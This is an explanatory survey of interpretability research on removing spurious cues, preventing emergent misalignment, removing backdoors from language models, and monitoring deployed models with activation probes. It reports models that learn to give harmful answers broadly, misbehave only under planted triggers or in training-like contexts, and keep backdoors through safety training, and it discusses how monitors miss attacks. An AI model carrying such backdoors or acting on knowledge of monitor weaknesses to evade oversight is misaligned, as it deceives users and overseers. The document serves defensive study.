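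A more sophisticated score would not help either. A second engineer might have the same biographies but want to classify people by gender. Both engineers would label every male professor 0 and every female nurse 1, so any score calculated from the model and this data would be the same for both. Yet the first engineer should remove the features for gender, and the second should remove the features for profession. A rule such as "keep the simpler feature" would keep the same feature in both cases, which would be wrong for one of them.

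Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, were in the second engineer's position. Their classifiers relied mostly on gender when they used activations from Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million weights, but mostly on profession when they used Gemma-2-2B. For Gemma, they therefore treated profession as the unwanted cue. With the best autoencoder they tried, removing the profession features raised accuracy on gender from 64 to 83 percent and lowered accuracy on profession from 86 to 65 percent. The same procedure worked for either cue because people had decided which one to remove.

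### Reading the features

The method that Marks and colleagues proposed is called SHIFT, for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. It has four steps:

1. Use sparse autoencoders to split the model's activations into features, and find the features that most affect the classifier's predictions.
2. Have a person read each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the features judged irrelevant.
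4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the original data.

Ablating every feature separately in the first step would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. In its simplest form, the estimate is

change in loss ≈ gradient × (0 − activation)

Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 and the loss falls by 0.3 for each unit of activation, so the gradient is −0.3. Switching the feature off should raise the loss by about −0.3 × (0 − 2) = 0.6. Because the gradient can change as the activation changes, the researchers measured it at ten points between the original activation and zero.

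For a classifier built on Pythia-70M, this search found 67 features. To interpret each one, the researchers looked at the passages of general text that activated it most strongly and at the words whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more probable, so they marked it for removal. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant.

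They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table gives its accuracy in percent. Accuracy on gender should be close to 50, the level of chance. The last column gives accuracy on profession for the group on which the classifier did worst.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
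| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Ablating 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Ablating 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT with retraining matched the overall accuracy of the oracle, which had learned from correctly labeled female professors and male nurses, even though the retraining used only the original one-sided data. With most of the gender information removed, the classifier had little to learn from except the words about work.

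The rows labeled "chosen with balanced data" show how well causal scores work when the missing labels are available. Marks and colleagues used those labels to find the 55 features in the circuit that contributed most to predicting gender. Ablating these features gave the same overall accuracy as ablating the ones a person chose, but lower accuracy for the worst group. Ablating neurons chosen with the same labels worked much worse. SHIFT could not be done with neurons because people could interpret almost none of them.

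Marks and colleagues report no control that ablates 55 of the 67 features at random. Random ablation would have spared only about two of the 12 relevant features on average, so the control would have helped show how much the person's judgments mattered. The match with the choices based on labels is good evidence that the judgments were informative, but it comes from one pair of professions and a very small model.

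### What the person supplied

The person made 67 yes-or-no decisions. Each required knowing roughly what a feature responded to and what the classifier was for. Marks and colleagues had also mapped the connections between features, but no one needed the map to decide that a feature for female names was irrelevant to someone's profession. No one had to explain how the classifier combined its features into an answer, either.

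People could tell gender was the wrong cue because they knew the classifier was supposed to recognize professions, not because of anything in the network or its training data. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about radiologists, who need to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features and can't learn this from a list of the pixels that influenced it.

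A person can supply such knowledge without reading any features. For the concept bottleneck in the table, Marks and colleagues chose 20 words related to the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure". For each biography, the classifier received only scores for how closely the model's representation of the biography matched its representation of each word. This raised accuracy on profession from 61.9 to 83.3 percent, most of the way to SHIFT's 88.5. Reading the features still gave clearly better results, especially for the worst group. This may be because a short list of words leaves out useful information and some of the words are associated with gender.

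Reading can also reveal a cue that nobody suspected, whereas collecting balanced examples requires knowing what to balance. In this experiment the researchers had built the gender problem into the data, so they did not test whether a reader would notice an unfamiliar cue.

### A language model as the judge

Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human reader with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. For each feature, they gave Claude five passages that strongly activated the feature and the five words the feature promoted most. Claude then rated, from 0 to 4, how related the feature was to each concept on a list, such as "gender" or "nurse".

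The researchers labeled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the judge's instructions where it disagreed with their labels. Agreement afterwards was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. These values may be slightly too high if the researchers measured them on the same examples they had used to adjust the instructions. The judge often gave a 0 to features that were related to a concept, so the researchers counted any score of 1 or more as related.

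To measure the result, they calculated how much of the possible improvement an ablation achieved:

score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − original accuracy)

For the human judgments in the earlier experiment, this is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. Karvonen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between many autoencoders' scores with and without the judge's filter, so the filter changed their ranking fairly little.

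*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a way to select features without a human or machine judge reading them. It trains a probe to predict the unwanted cue and ablates the features that contribute most to the probe. But this requires labels for gender, so someone must already have decided that gender is the problem. It also requires biographies in which the gender and profession labels differ, because the two sets of labels are identical in the original data. The method therefore relies on information that was missing from the original problem. This is acceptable in a benchmark, where the researchers know the answer, but an engineer without that information could not use the method.

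These automated scores are also a doubtful way to compare autoencoders. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the version of the test in SAEBench. When the usual ten features were removed, the scores of two of the four autoencoders got worse with more training. On artificial data, where the true features were known, removing many features produced scores that were negatively correlated with the autoencoders' real quality. A high score on the automated test is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder separates concepts cleanly. These findings don't undermine the original biographies result, which measured accuracy directly on balanced data.

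So a human doesn't have to judge which features are relevant. Matching a feature to a named concept is a reading task, and a language model from 2024 could already do it moderately well. People still supplied the list of concepts and decided which ones the classifier should ignore. For professions and gender, a language model could probably make that decision too, since its training data covers both extensively. It would be using the same kind of outside knowledge as a person, and the engineer would have to trust it to identify the purpose of the task correctly.

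### When a test separates the two behaviors

A similar ambiguity arises when engineers fine-tune a language model. Training examples of bad financial advice, for instance, fit both a narrow lesson (give bad advice about money) and a broad one (be harmful). Models trained on them often learn some of the broad lesson and give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment.

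Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses judgments of relevance during training to change how a model generalizes. People first interpret directions in the model's activations and decide which are unwanted. The training procedure then removes those directions, so the model has to learn the task without them.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to get the same kind of benefit without having anyone interpret the features. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice, which raised the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 0 to 40 percent. They then looked for sparse autoencoder features whose activations had changed and tested them by steering. A feature qualified if steering the original model with it caused misaligned answers and steering the fine-tuned model in the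 opposite direction reduced them. They kept the 20 features with the strongest effects that didn't make the answers too incoherent.

Next, they fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty:

total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × penalty

The penalty applies only when one of the 20 features moves in the harmful direction from its value in the original model, and it grows with the square of the difference. If a feature that promotes misalignment has an activation of 1.0 in the original model and 1.5 in the new one, it adds 0.25 to the penalty. If its activation falls to 0.8, it adds nothing. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

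At one strong setting, the method reduced misalignment by an average of 93 percent across six kinds of bad advice and insecure code. Incoherent answers became 2.72 percentage points more common, and the model's performance on the narrow task fell by about 4 percent. Penalizing random features, or features chosen only because their activations had changed most, reduced misalignment less or not at all, so the full reduction depended on the specific features that the causal tests had identified.

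Misalignment gradually returned with longer training, even under a strong penalty. A new search at the same layer found other features that could also control misalignment, which suggests that the model had learned another way to produce the behavior. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized both the original and the new features, misalignment stayed lower.

The researchers did not need to read the 20 features because they had a test that separated the narrow behavior from the broad one. They could ask questions unrelated to finance and have language models judge whether the answers were harmful. The biographies problem has no equivalent test unless someone finds or writes a biography of a female professor or a male nurse. Once such a test exists, causal localization is enough to choose features, even if the training data is ambiguous.

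### Balanced examples and plain instructions

If an engineer can get examples that separate the cues, training on them may be easier than searching the network. The oracle in the biographies experiment was trained on balanced data in the ordinary way and had the highest worst-group accuracy. Marks and colleagues did not test how many balanced examples a classifier would need, and a small number might be enough. An engineer who knew that gender was the problem could create them by changing the names and pronouns in existing biographies. A current language model might need no training, since the engineer could ask it to name the person's profession.

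Plain instructions can also change what a model learns from ambiguous data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples in three settings that normally produce emergent misalignment. When tested without the instruction, the models showed much less misalignment than usual but kept the narrow behavior. A likely reason is that the instruction already accounts for the bad answers, so training puts less pressure on the model to become malicious in general. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, point out that changing a prompt is simpler than other changes to training, such as concept ablation fine-tuning.

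Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several methods on four sets of harmful training data. Mixing in good examples worked best overall, provided that the researchers chose the examples carefully. They gave priority to examples that a normal model predicted well and deliberately misaligned models predicted badly:

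priority ≈ (misaligned models' loss − normal model's loss) / normal model's loss

An answer with losses of 3.0 and 2.0 has a priority of 0.5. Calculating this requires only the models' predictions, not knowledge of their internals. Randomly chosen examples were less effective and made the answers less coherent. The inoculation instruction worked well in a model with 32 billion weights but less well in one with 7 billion. It also weakened the narrow behavior, contrary to what Tan and colleagues had found. Steering toward an "evil" direction during training also prevented misalignment, but the model could fail to learn its task in reinforcement learning.

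Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that their method gave a better trade-off than the inoculation instruction and three other alternatives. They did not compare it with carefully chosen good examples, the method that had worked best for Kaczér and colleagues, so it is unclear whether finding the features works any better than the best ordinary method. Orgad and colleagues want interpretability research to make this comparison routinely.

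A plain instruction may also hide a behavior instead of preventing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes how a model can learn to misbehave only in contexts that resemble its training. It cites an experiment with a small Llama model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The instructions that best prevented misalignment in normal use also triggered it most strongly when the experimenter reused them after training.

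These alternatives all require knowledge or examples that engineers may not have. To collect or create balanced examples, an engineer must know which cue is at fault and be able to label cases where the cues disagree. An engineer can easily change the pronouns in a biography but can't easily turn an X-ray from one hospital into an X-ray from another. Marks and colleagues also worry about advanced models trained on human approval. If people can't reliably tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, they can't label the examples that would separate the two. An instruction to the model also requires the person writing it to know which cue to name.

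SHIFT is most useful when labels are unavailable but the features are easy to interpret. Human approval may be a hard cue for it to remove as well. A reader might struggle to tell a feature for "correct" from one for "what an evaluator would accept", because both would respond to nearly the same text.

### Mislabeled features

If a reader removes a relevant feature by mistake, the classifier gets worse at its task, and ordinary tests may show the damage. Mistakenly keeping an irrelevant feature is harder to notice. If a feature for women's names survives because someone labeled it "medical staff", accuracy on the original data stays high, since the names still predict the right answer there. Retraining on that data can make the classifier rely on the names more. The mistake appears only when the classifier is tested on female professors or male nurses, and then mainly in the results for the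 worst group. In the biographies experiment, SHIFT without retraining and the choice based on balanced labels had the same overall accuracy, but their accuracy for the worst group differed by 13 points.

Human readers make systematic mistakes. In a separate exercise, Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to describe features and rate how interpretable they were. The annotators often named a subject, such as politics, and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. The features in the biographies circuit were unusually easy to interpret, with an average rating of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 52.8 for random features. Many of these features responded to gendered names or pronouns, and subtler cues would probably lead to more errors.

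The autoencoders failed to capture between 1 and 15 percent of the variation in the model's activations, and an unwanted cue could remain in that part, where a person reading the features would not see it. Once someone has named a cue, an engineer can check whether the model still uses it without new labels. In the biographies task, the engineer could change only the names and pronouns in a biography and see whether the predicted profession changes.

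## Removing a backdoor

A backdoor's trigger is also a cue that a model should not use, but the attacker picks one that ordinary inputs almost never contain, so ordinary tests do not detect the backdoor. The attacker typically plants the backdoor by adding a few training examples that pair the trigger with an unwanted response.

Researchers judge a repair by two measures. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's response, and clean performance is how well the model does without the trigger. A good repair brings attack success close to zero and leaves clean performance alone. What the engineer has to find depends on what they already know:

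| Already known | Still to be found |
|---|---|
| The trigger | Components that turn the trigger into the response |
| Only the unwanted behavior | Components or internal states that any backdoor with this behavior would use |
| Neither | Some sign inside the model that it has a backdoor at all |

An engineer who knows the trigger can also skip searching inside the model, and instead insert the trigger into ordinary prompts and train the model to answer normally. This is the baseline against which to compare any method that looks inside the model.

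### Pruning image classifiers

The early defenses came from image classification, where a trigger might be a small colored patch. Fine-Pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in 2018, assumes that a backdoor occupies neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images. The engineer runs clean images through the network, removes the least active neurons, and fine-tunes the rest on clean images. The engineer doesn't need to know the trigger or interpret any neuron. But if a neuron responds both to a blue trigger patch and to blue sky, it is active on clean images too, so the method doesn't remove it.

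Adversarial neuron pruning, from 2021, removes the most sensitive neurons instead of inactive ones. It finds them by searching for small neuron perturbations that make the network misclassify clean images, on the theory that slightly perturbing a backdoor neuron can produce the attacker's response without the trigger. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) notes that earlier pruning defenses also reduced performance.

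Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, estimated each component's effect on each prediction. They ablated many random sets of components and recorded the margin, which is how far the correct class leads the strongest wrong one. They then fitted a score to every component:

predicted margin = constant + sum of the scores of the components left in place

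If a component scores −0.4 on an image with the trigger and 0 on the same image without it, ablating the component should raise the margin by 0.4 on the first image and leave the margin on the second unchanged. Shah and colleagues ablated the components whose scores fell most when the trigger was added.

Their test used a small image classifier, ResNet-18, trained on data in which half the airplane pictures contained a blue square. The classifier's accuracy was 89 percent on clean test images but only 37 percent when the researchers added the square. They needed only ten pairs of images, each with one image containing the square and one without it, to choose 25 components, about 1 percent of the total. Ablating these components raised accuracy on images with the square to 84 percent and changed clean accuracy by no more than one percentage point. The researchers did not have to work out what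 any of the 25 components detected, but they needed to know the trigger to make the pairs.

### Tracing a known trigger in a language model

It is harder to tell whether a backdoor is gone from a language model, because the model can produce any text. Researchers have moved from pruning inactive neurons to tracing the trigger's effect. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* traced backdoors mainly to feed-forward modules in early layers and edited the backdoors by replacing those modules with engineered substitutes.

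Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, traced backdoors to attention heads instead. They averaged each head's output over prompts with the trigger, copied the average into a run without the trigger, and measured how much more probable the attacker's response became. They then tried two repairs. The first ablated the 32 highest-scoring heads, about 3 percent of the total. The second summed those heads' average outputs into a "backdoor vector" and subtracted it from the activations at a single layer. As a control, they built vectors from 32 random heads. The table gives attack success in percent, using the best layer for each vector.

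| Model | Attacker's response | No repair | Heads ablated | Vector subtracted | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wrong label | 100.0 | 9.7 | 1.6 | 92.3 |
| | Fixed refusal | 100.0 | 69.5 | 4.7 | 89.8 |
| | Harmful answer | 75.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong label | 91.9 | 30.7 | 0.0 | 89.7 |
| | Fixed refusal | 100.0 | 90.6 | 25.0 | 93.4 |
| | Harmful answer | 78.9 | 54.3 | 55.9 | 73.1 |

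Ablation brought attack success below 10 percent in only two of the six cases. The vector usually lowered it much more, and the random vectors lowered it very little. But the random-vector control has the same weakness that Wang and Veitch found in experiments on truthfulness. The random heads supplied a poorer direction as well as a different location.

An independent reproduction, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, found that Llama-2 still refused about 99 percent of triggered requests after the ablation of 32 heads. For the fixed refusal, Yu and colleagues had counted an attack as successful only if the model produced one exact sentence. The ablated model produced that sentence about 65 percent of the time, and the rest of the time it nearly always refused in other words, for example with "We are sorry" in place of "I am sorry".

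The reproduction therefore proposed a measure based on good answers, as judged by another language model:

behavioral attack success = 1 − (share of good answers after repair / share expected without the trigger)

With the vector subtracted, 30.5 percent of Llama-2's answers were good, compared with an expected 65.6 percent. Behavioral attack success was therefore 1 − 0.305/0.656, or about 54 percent, while the exact-sentence measure gave less than 5 percent. Layer 20 scored best on the exact-sentence measure, but almost 70 percent of the answers there were one slightly different refusal. Subtracting the vector at layer 11 instead produced about ten times as many good answers. Ablating heads also made both models worse on clean prompts, and in Qwen this began with just two heads, before ablation had much effect on the backdoor. These tests covered only the fixed refusal, the case where counting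 an exact sentence is most misleading.

*SafeSeek* learns which neurons to switch off, and it restored normal answers better. For a fixed-refusal backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ablating 0.42 percent of the neurons cut attack success on a new dataset from 100 to 0.4 percent. The model's answers to triggered prompts then matched the reference answers about as well as they had before the backdoor was planted, and its accuracy on grade-school math fell only from 72.5 to 72.0 percent. The method did less well when the trigger was a poetic style instead of a phrase, leaving attack success on new data at 30.1 percent for Llama, though only 6.6 percent for Qwen3-8B.

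One variant of the method reduced attack success to zero by damaging the model so badly that it scored zero on the math test. *SafeSeek* also tried fine-tuning only the neurons it had located, about 1 percent of the weights. This removed the backdoor about as well as LoRA or fine-tuning the whole model, so knowing the location made the repair more efficient but no more complete.

### Protecting the ability to refuse

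Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, removed a backdoor direction from a model's weights. They computed the direction as the difference between the model's average activations on responses with and without the trigger, then edited the middle and later layers so that they no longer wrote along it. In one test on Gemma-3-4B, this cut attack success to 5.5 percent. It also made the model give harmful answers 14 percentage points more often, because the backdoor direction overlapped with directions the model used to refuse harmful requests.

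Kim and colleagues therefore estimated four refusal directions from refusals and compliant answers, and changed the edit to protect them. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the backdoor direction is (0.6, 0.8), the refusal direction is (1, 0), and a layer writes (2, 1). The amount along the backdoor direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Plain removal subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (0.8, −0.6) and shrinks the refusal part from 2 to 0.8. The protected edit changes only the second number, giving (2, −1.5). This keeps the refusal part at 2 and reduces the amount along the backdoor direction to 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.

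With this protection and a correction for drift between layers, the increase in harmful answers fell from 14 to 5.8 points, and attack success was 3 percent. Protecting only one refusal direction left the increase at 11.6 points. Knowing the directions' role in refusal improved the repair. A safety test would have revealed the damage, but not which directions to protect. The researchers still had no explanation of how the model recognized the trigger, and they identified the refusal directions from labeled examples, without interpreting any features.

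They compared the full method, NEEDLE, with four others on six backdoors. CROW fine-tunes the model while encouraging activations to keep similar directions from one layer to the next. BD-VAX plants backdoors in copies of the model, uses the resulting weight changes to find suspicious components, suppresses those components and then fine-tunes the model. The table gives average attack success in percent.

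| Method | Uses the trigger? | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| Fine-tuning on clean prompts | No | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| CROW | No | 5.0 | 63.3 |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6 | 27.8 |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger inserted | Yes | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7 | 5.0 |

Fine-tuning with the trigger usually worked better than its average suggests. On the backdoors that produced insults or refusals, it cut attack success to 1 percent or less, and it beat NEEDLE in seven of eight comparisons. Its average attack success is high because it failed on the two backdoors that inserted unwanted text into code, where attack success stayed between 84 and 92 percent. NEEDLE reduced these to zero. However, Kim and colleagues estimated NEEDLE's direction for the code backdoors from coding prompts but trained the baseline on general instructions. Fine-tuning on coding prompts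 that contain the trigger would be a fairer comparison.

NEEDLE had a clearer advantage in side effects. When the backdoor made the model refuse, fine-tuning with the trigger taught the model to refuse less in general, and harmful answers rose by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 points with NEEDLE. Attack success after NEEDLE was highest on these backdoors, reaching 15.5 percent in Qwen, because the method had to remove one kind of refusal while preserving the rest.

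### When only the behavior is known

An engineer who knows what a backdoor does, but not what triggers it, may be unable to remove it with more safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training removes a deliberately planted backdoor. The planted behavior could survive standard safety training, as Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues note in *LLM Forensics* (2026). This is less surprising when the training prompts don't contain the trigger, because the model then never produces the bad response for training to correct.

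Latent adversarial training tries to get around this by searching for a change to the model's internal activations, rather than to its input text, that produces bad behavior. It then trains the model to behave well despite that change, which stands in for the unknown trigger's effect. Orgad and colleagues cite 2024 work by Casper and colleagues that removed backdoors this way. BEEAR, a related method, searches for changes to the embeddings, the numbers that represent the input text inside the model.

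In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted a second backdoor with the same effect as the unknown one but with a trigger they chose. They then trained the model to respond properly to that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor would disappear too. They tested this on versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that answered harmful requests when the prompt contained a particular string, literary style or sentence structure. The table gives attack success in percent.

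| Method | String | Style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 83.8 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6 | 87.9 | 24.2 |
| Magnitude pruning | 74.8 | 91.9 | 70.7 |
| CROW | 75.8 | 90.9 | 76.8 |
| BEEAR | 8.1 | 58.6 | 16.2 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0 | 7.1 | 2.0 |

BEEAR did well against the string backdoor but reduced the model's helpfulness score from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. The dummy method left Llama's helpfulness intact but lowered Mistral's from about 4.6 to 4.0–4.2.

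Iwahana and colleagues chose this approach because different triggers for the same behavior changed the model's activations in similar directions. In the middle and later layers, cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. They acknowledge that similar outputs may partly explain the similar directions. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), which also uses known backdoors to remove unknown ones, provides some causal evidence for shared components. Removing the selectivity of a single attention head in certain layers lowered attack success by 38 to 60 percent across several types of trigger.

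The dummy method doesn't require anyone to explain or even locate the shared mechanism, but it does require a correct guess about the original backdoor's behavior. A dummy backdoor that produced insults did not reliably remove one that produced harmful answers. Iwahana and colleagues also report no control that trains the model to refuse prompts containing the new trigger without first planting the dummy backdoor, so it is unclear how much the planting contributes.

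### When neither is known

CROW and BD-VAX are designed for engineers who know neither the trigger nor the behavior, but their results are uneven. In Kim and colleagues' tests, CROW almost eliminated the backdoors in Gemma but left most of them working in Qwen. It also reduced Gemma's general ability by about 15 percent and raised its harmful answers by nearly 20 points.

An engineer can instead look for signs of a backdoor. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* reports that attention heads in compromised models become unusually similar when the input contains a trigger. The engineer can measure this similarity without knowing the trigger, but the effect appears only on inputs that contain the trigger.

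Antoun and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could help in a blind audit. They used Gaperon, a family of models in which the developers had planted harmless trigger phrases that switch the output from English to French or German. When the autoencoders' training text contained no trigger phrases, the autoencoders often failed to reproduce the trigger's signal. In one layer of the 8-billion-weight model, replacing the activations with the autoencoder's version was enough to reduce the switch to French to 16 percent of triggered prompts and the switch to German to zero. Someone reading that autoencoder's features would probably have missed the mechanism. In a later layer, the autoencoders preserved the signal, and ablating selected features roughly halved the switching. But they selected those features using the known triggers, which a blind auditor would not have.

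### What a readable mechanism adds

Understanding the mechanism might help an engineer check that they removed the right thing. Antoun and colleagues show that finding features that recognize the trigger is not enough. In one middle layer of the larger Gaperon model, they found features that separated triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly, both in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward modules and in the running total that layers pass on. Only features in the running total gave much control over the model's switch to French. Ablating a set of them reduced the share of triggered prompts that caused the switch from 82 to 3 percent. In another run, ablating the selected attention features, including one that detected the trigger perfectly, had no effect.

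Someone who labeled that attention feature "the trigger phrase" would have been right about what it responded to but wrong to expect that removing it would disable the backdoor. A feature in the last layer could also mislead a reader, because it mostly promoted common French words, yet ablating the selected features there did not reduce the switching. It seems to have reflected a choice of French that was determined in earlier layers. The researchers told these roles apart by intervening on the features rather than by reading them. A detector that can't remove a backdoor may still be useful for monitoring.

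Knowing the mechanism can also help engineers anticipate side effects. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that the heads processing Gaperon's triggers overlapped with those that normally encode the output language. The overlap, measured as the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either, was between 0.18 and 0.43. Two groups of ten heads with an overlap of 0.43 would share six. An engineer who knew this would check whether ablating whole heads damaged ordinary French. For such models, the overlap also casts doubt on Fine-Pruning's assumption that backdoor components are inactive on clean text, because normal processing uses some of the same components.

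A readable trigger should help an engineer search for related ones, such as synonyms, other word orders or similar phrases. This search is worth doing because a word can act as a trigger before the model is trained on it. In the Llama model with only the random-string backdoor, Iwahana and colleagues' own trigger word produced harmful answers to 33 percent of harmful requests before they trained the model on it, compared with 5 percent without a trigger. In the reproduction of Yu and colleagues' work, related inputs could also set off the backdoor, but the repairs were not tested on them. People have used interpretability tools to rediscover planted triggers, but none of these removal studies used an account of the mechanism to predict a new trigger and then confirm it.

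The best evidence about a backdoor's source comes from tracing behavior to training examples. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) ranked training examples by their estimated influence on the backdoored answer in a model with an attack success rate of 80.9 percent. Removing the top 10 percent of examples cut that rate to about 5 percent, with little change in clean accuracy. The ranking depended heavily on how the behavior was measured. Its average precision was 0.872 using the model's score for the specific answer, but only 0.481 using the model's loss on the response.

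*Daunce* (2025) reports that such tracing can work even without access to a model's internals, including on GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini. For prompts that triggered the backdoor, the most influential training examples consistently included poisoned ones. Some of the retrieved examples also shared a grammatical pattern around the trigger word, which could help an investigator identify the trigger. Tracing requires training records and an example of the bad behavior, but no explanation of what the model's components do. It could show which dataset introduced a backdoor, though not who put it there or why.

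### Other triggers may remain

An attack success rate is always measured on particular triggers. Suppose a model has two backdoors and the engineer knows about only one. If a repair disables only that one, the attack success rate on its trigger falls to zero, and clean tests look normal because they contain neither trigger. Testing every possible trigger is impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and a trigger can also be a style or a sentence structure.

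Sometimes one repair removes several backdoors. Iwahana and colleagues planted three backdoors with the same harmful effect in one Llama model, and removing a dummy backdoor reduced attack success to 3 percent or less for all three. There is less reason to expect this when the effects differ. Even for Gaperon's two language switches, Antoun and colleagues found features that detected both triggers in only 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in the larger model, and in none of the 10 in the smaller one.

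*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) tests this more directly by planting eight backdoors with different effects in the same model, removing one at a time, and measuring the others. The test was possible because every trigger was known. An engineer who downloads a model has no list of its triggers, and can report only which triggers and variants they tried and how the model responded.

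## Monitoring a model while it runs

An engineer who can't list every trigger or remove every dangerous ability can still watch the model while people use it. A monitor raises an alarm when it detects a specified event, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. Most monitors are text classifiers, often a second language model that reads the conversation. An internal monitor, usually a probe, reads activations the main model has already computed, so it takes far less compute to run.

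### Building a probe

The engineer first has to define the event the monitor should detect, and can't get that definition from inside the model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for exchanges that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that ask Google's Gemini to help with cyberattacks.

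The next step is to collect labeled examples. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write and label their examples, then discarded those that a simple word-counting classifier could classify by telltale words. At Google DeepMind, security experts labeled real attack prompts and harmless questions that resemble them, such as how a famous data breach happened.

The engineer then trains the probe. The simplest kind calculates, for each token,

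probability of the event = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the list of activations, w holds one learned weight per activation, and b is a learned constant. If x is (2, −1), w is (1.5, 0.5) and b is −1, then z is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82. The engineer also has to choose a rule for combining the scores of many tokens, such as averaging them, and a layer to read. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B because an early version of their probe worked best there.

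The probe raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold, and the threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They tested the probe on data that differed from its training data, including longer prompts and new jailbreaks. Someone also has to decide whether an alarm blocks the response or sends the exchange to a larger model or a person.

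Monitoring a model with a probe requires knowledge of the task and of the probe's errors. The choice of layer shows only where a classifier can read the information, and nobody has to intervene on the model to find out what causes its behavior.

### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose a model handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. It raises 90 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore 90/1,090, or about 8 percent. If every alarm led to a refusal, about eleven out of twelve refusals would go to people who had asked for nothing harmful.

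A second stage can fix this. Suppose a larger model rereads the flagged exchanges and confirms 90 percent of the harmful ones and 1 percent of the harmless ones. The last row of the table uses a looser probe, which flags 99 percent of harmful exchanges and 5 percent of harmless ones.

| Monitor | Exchanges reread | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict probe alone | 0 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
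| Strict probe, then larger model | 1,090 | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Loose probe, then larger model | about 50,100 | 89 | 500 | 15% |

With the strict probe, the larger model reads only about one exchange in 900, and precision rises to 89 percent, but the system misses nine more attacks. Loosening the probe recovers eight of those nine but sends many more harmless exchanges to the larger model, which must then be better at rejecting them. The calculation also assumes that the larger model doesn't make the same errors as the probe. If harmless uses of the word "exploit" trigger both, the larger model will confirm many of the probe's false alarms.

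### High-stakes exchanges and deception

McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on real and synthetic conversations unlike the training examples. They measured AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen high-stakes exchange a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The best probes averaged more than 0.91. Language models with 8 to 12 billion weights did about as well by reading the text, but used roughly a million times as much computing power.

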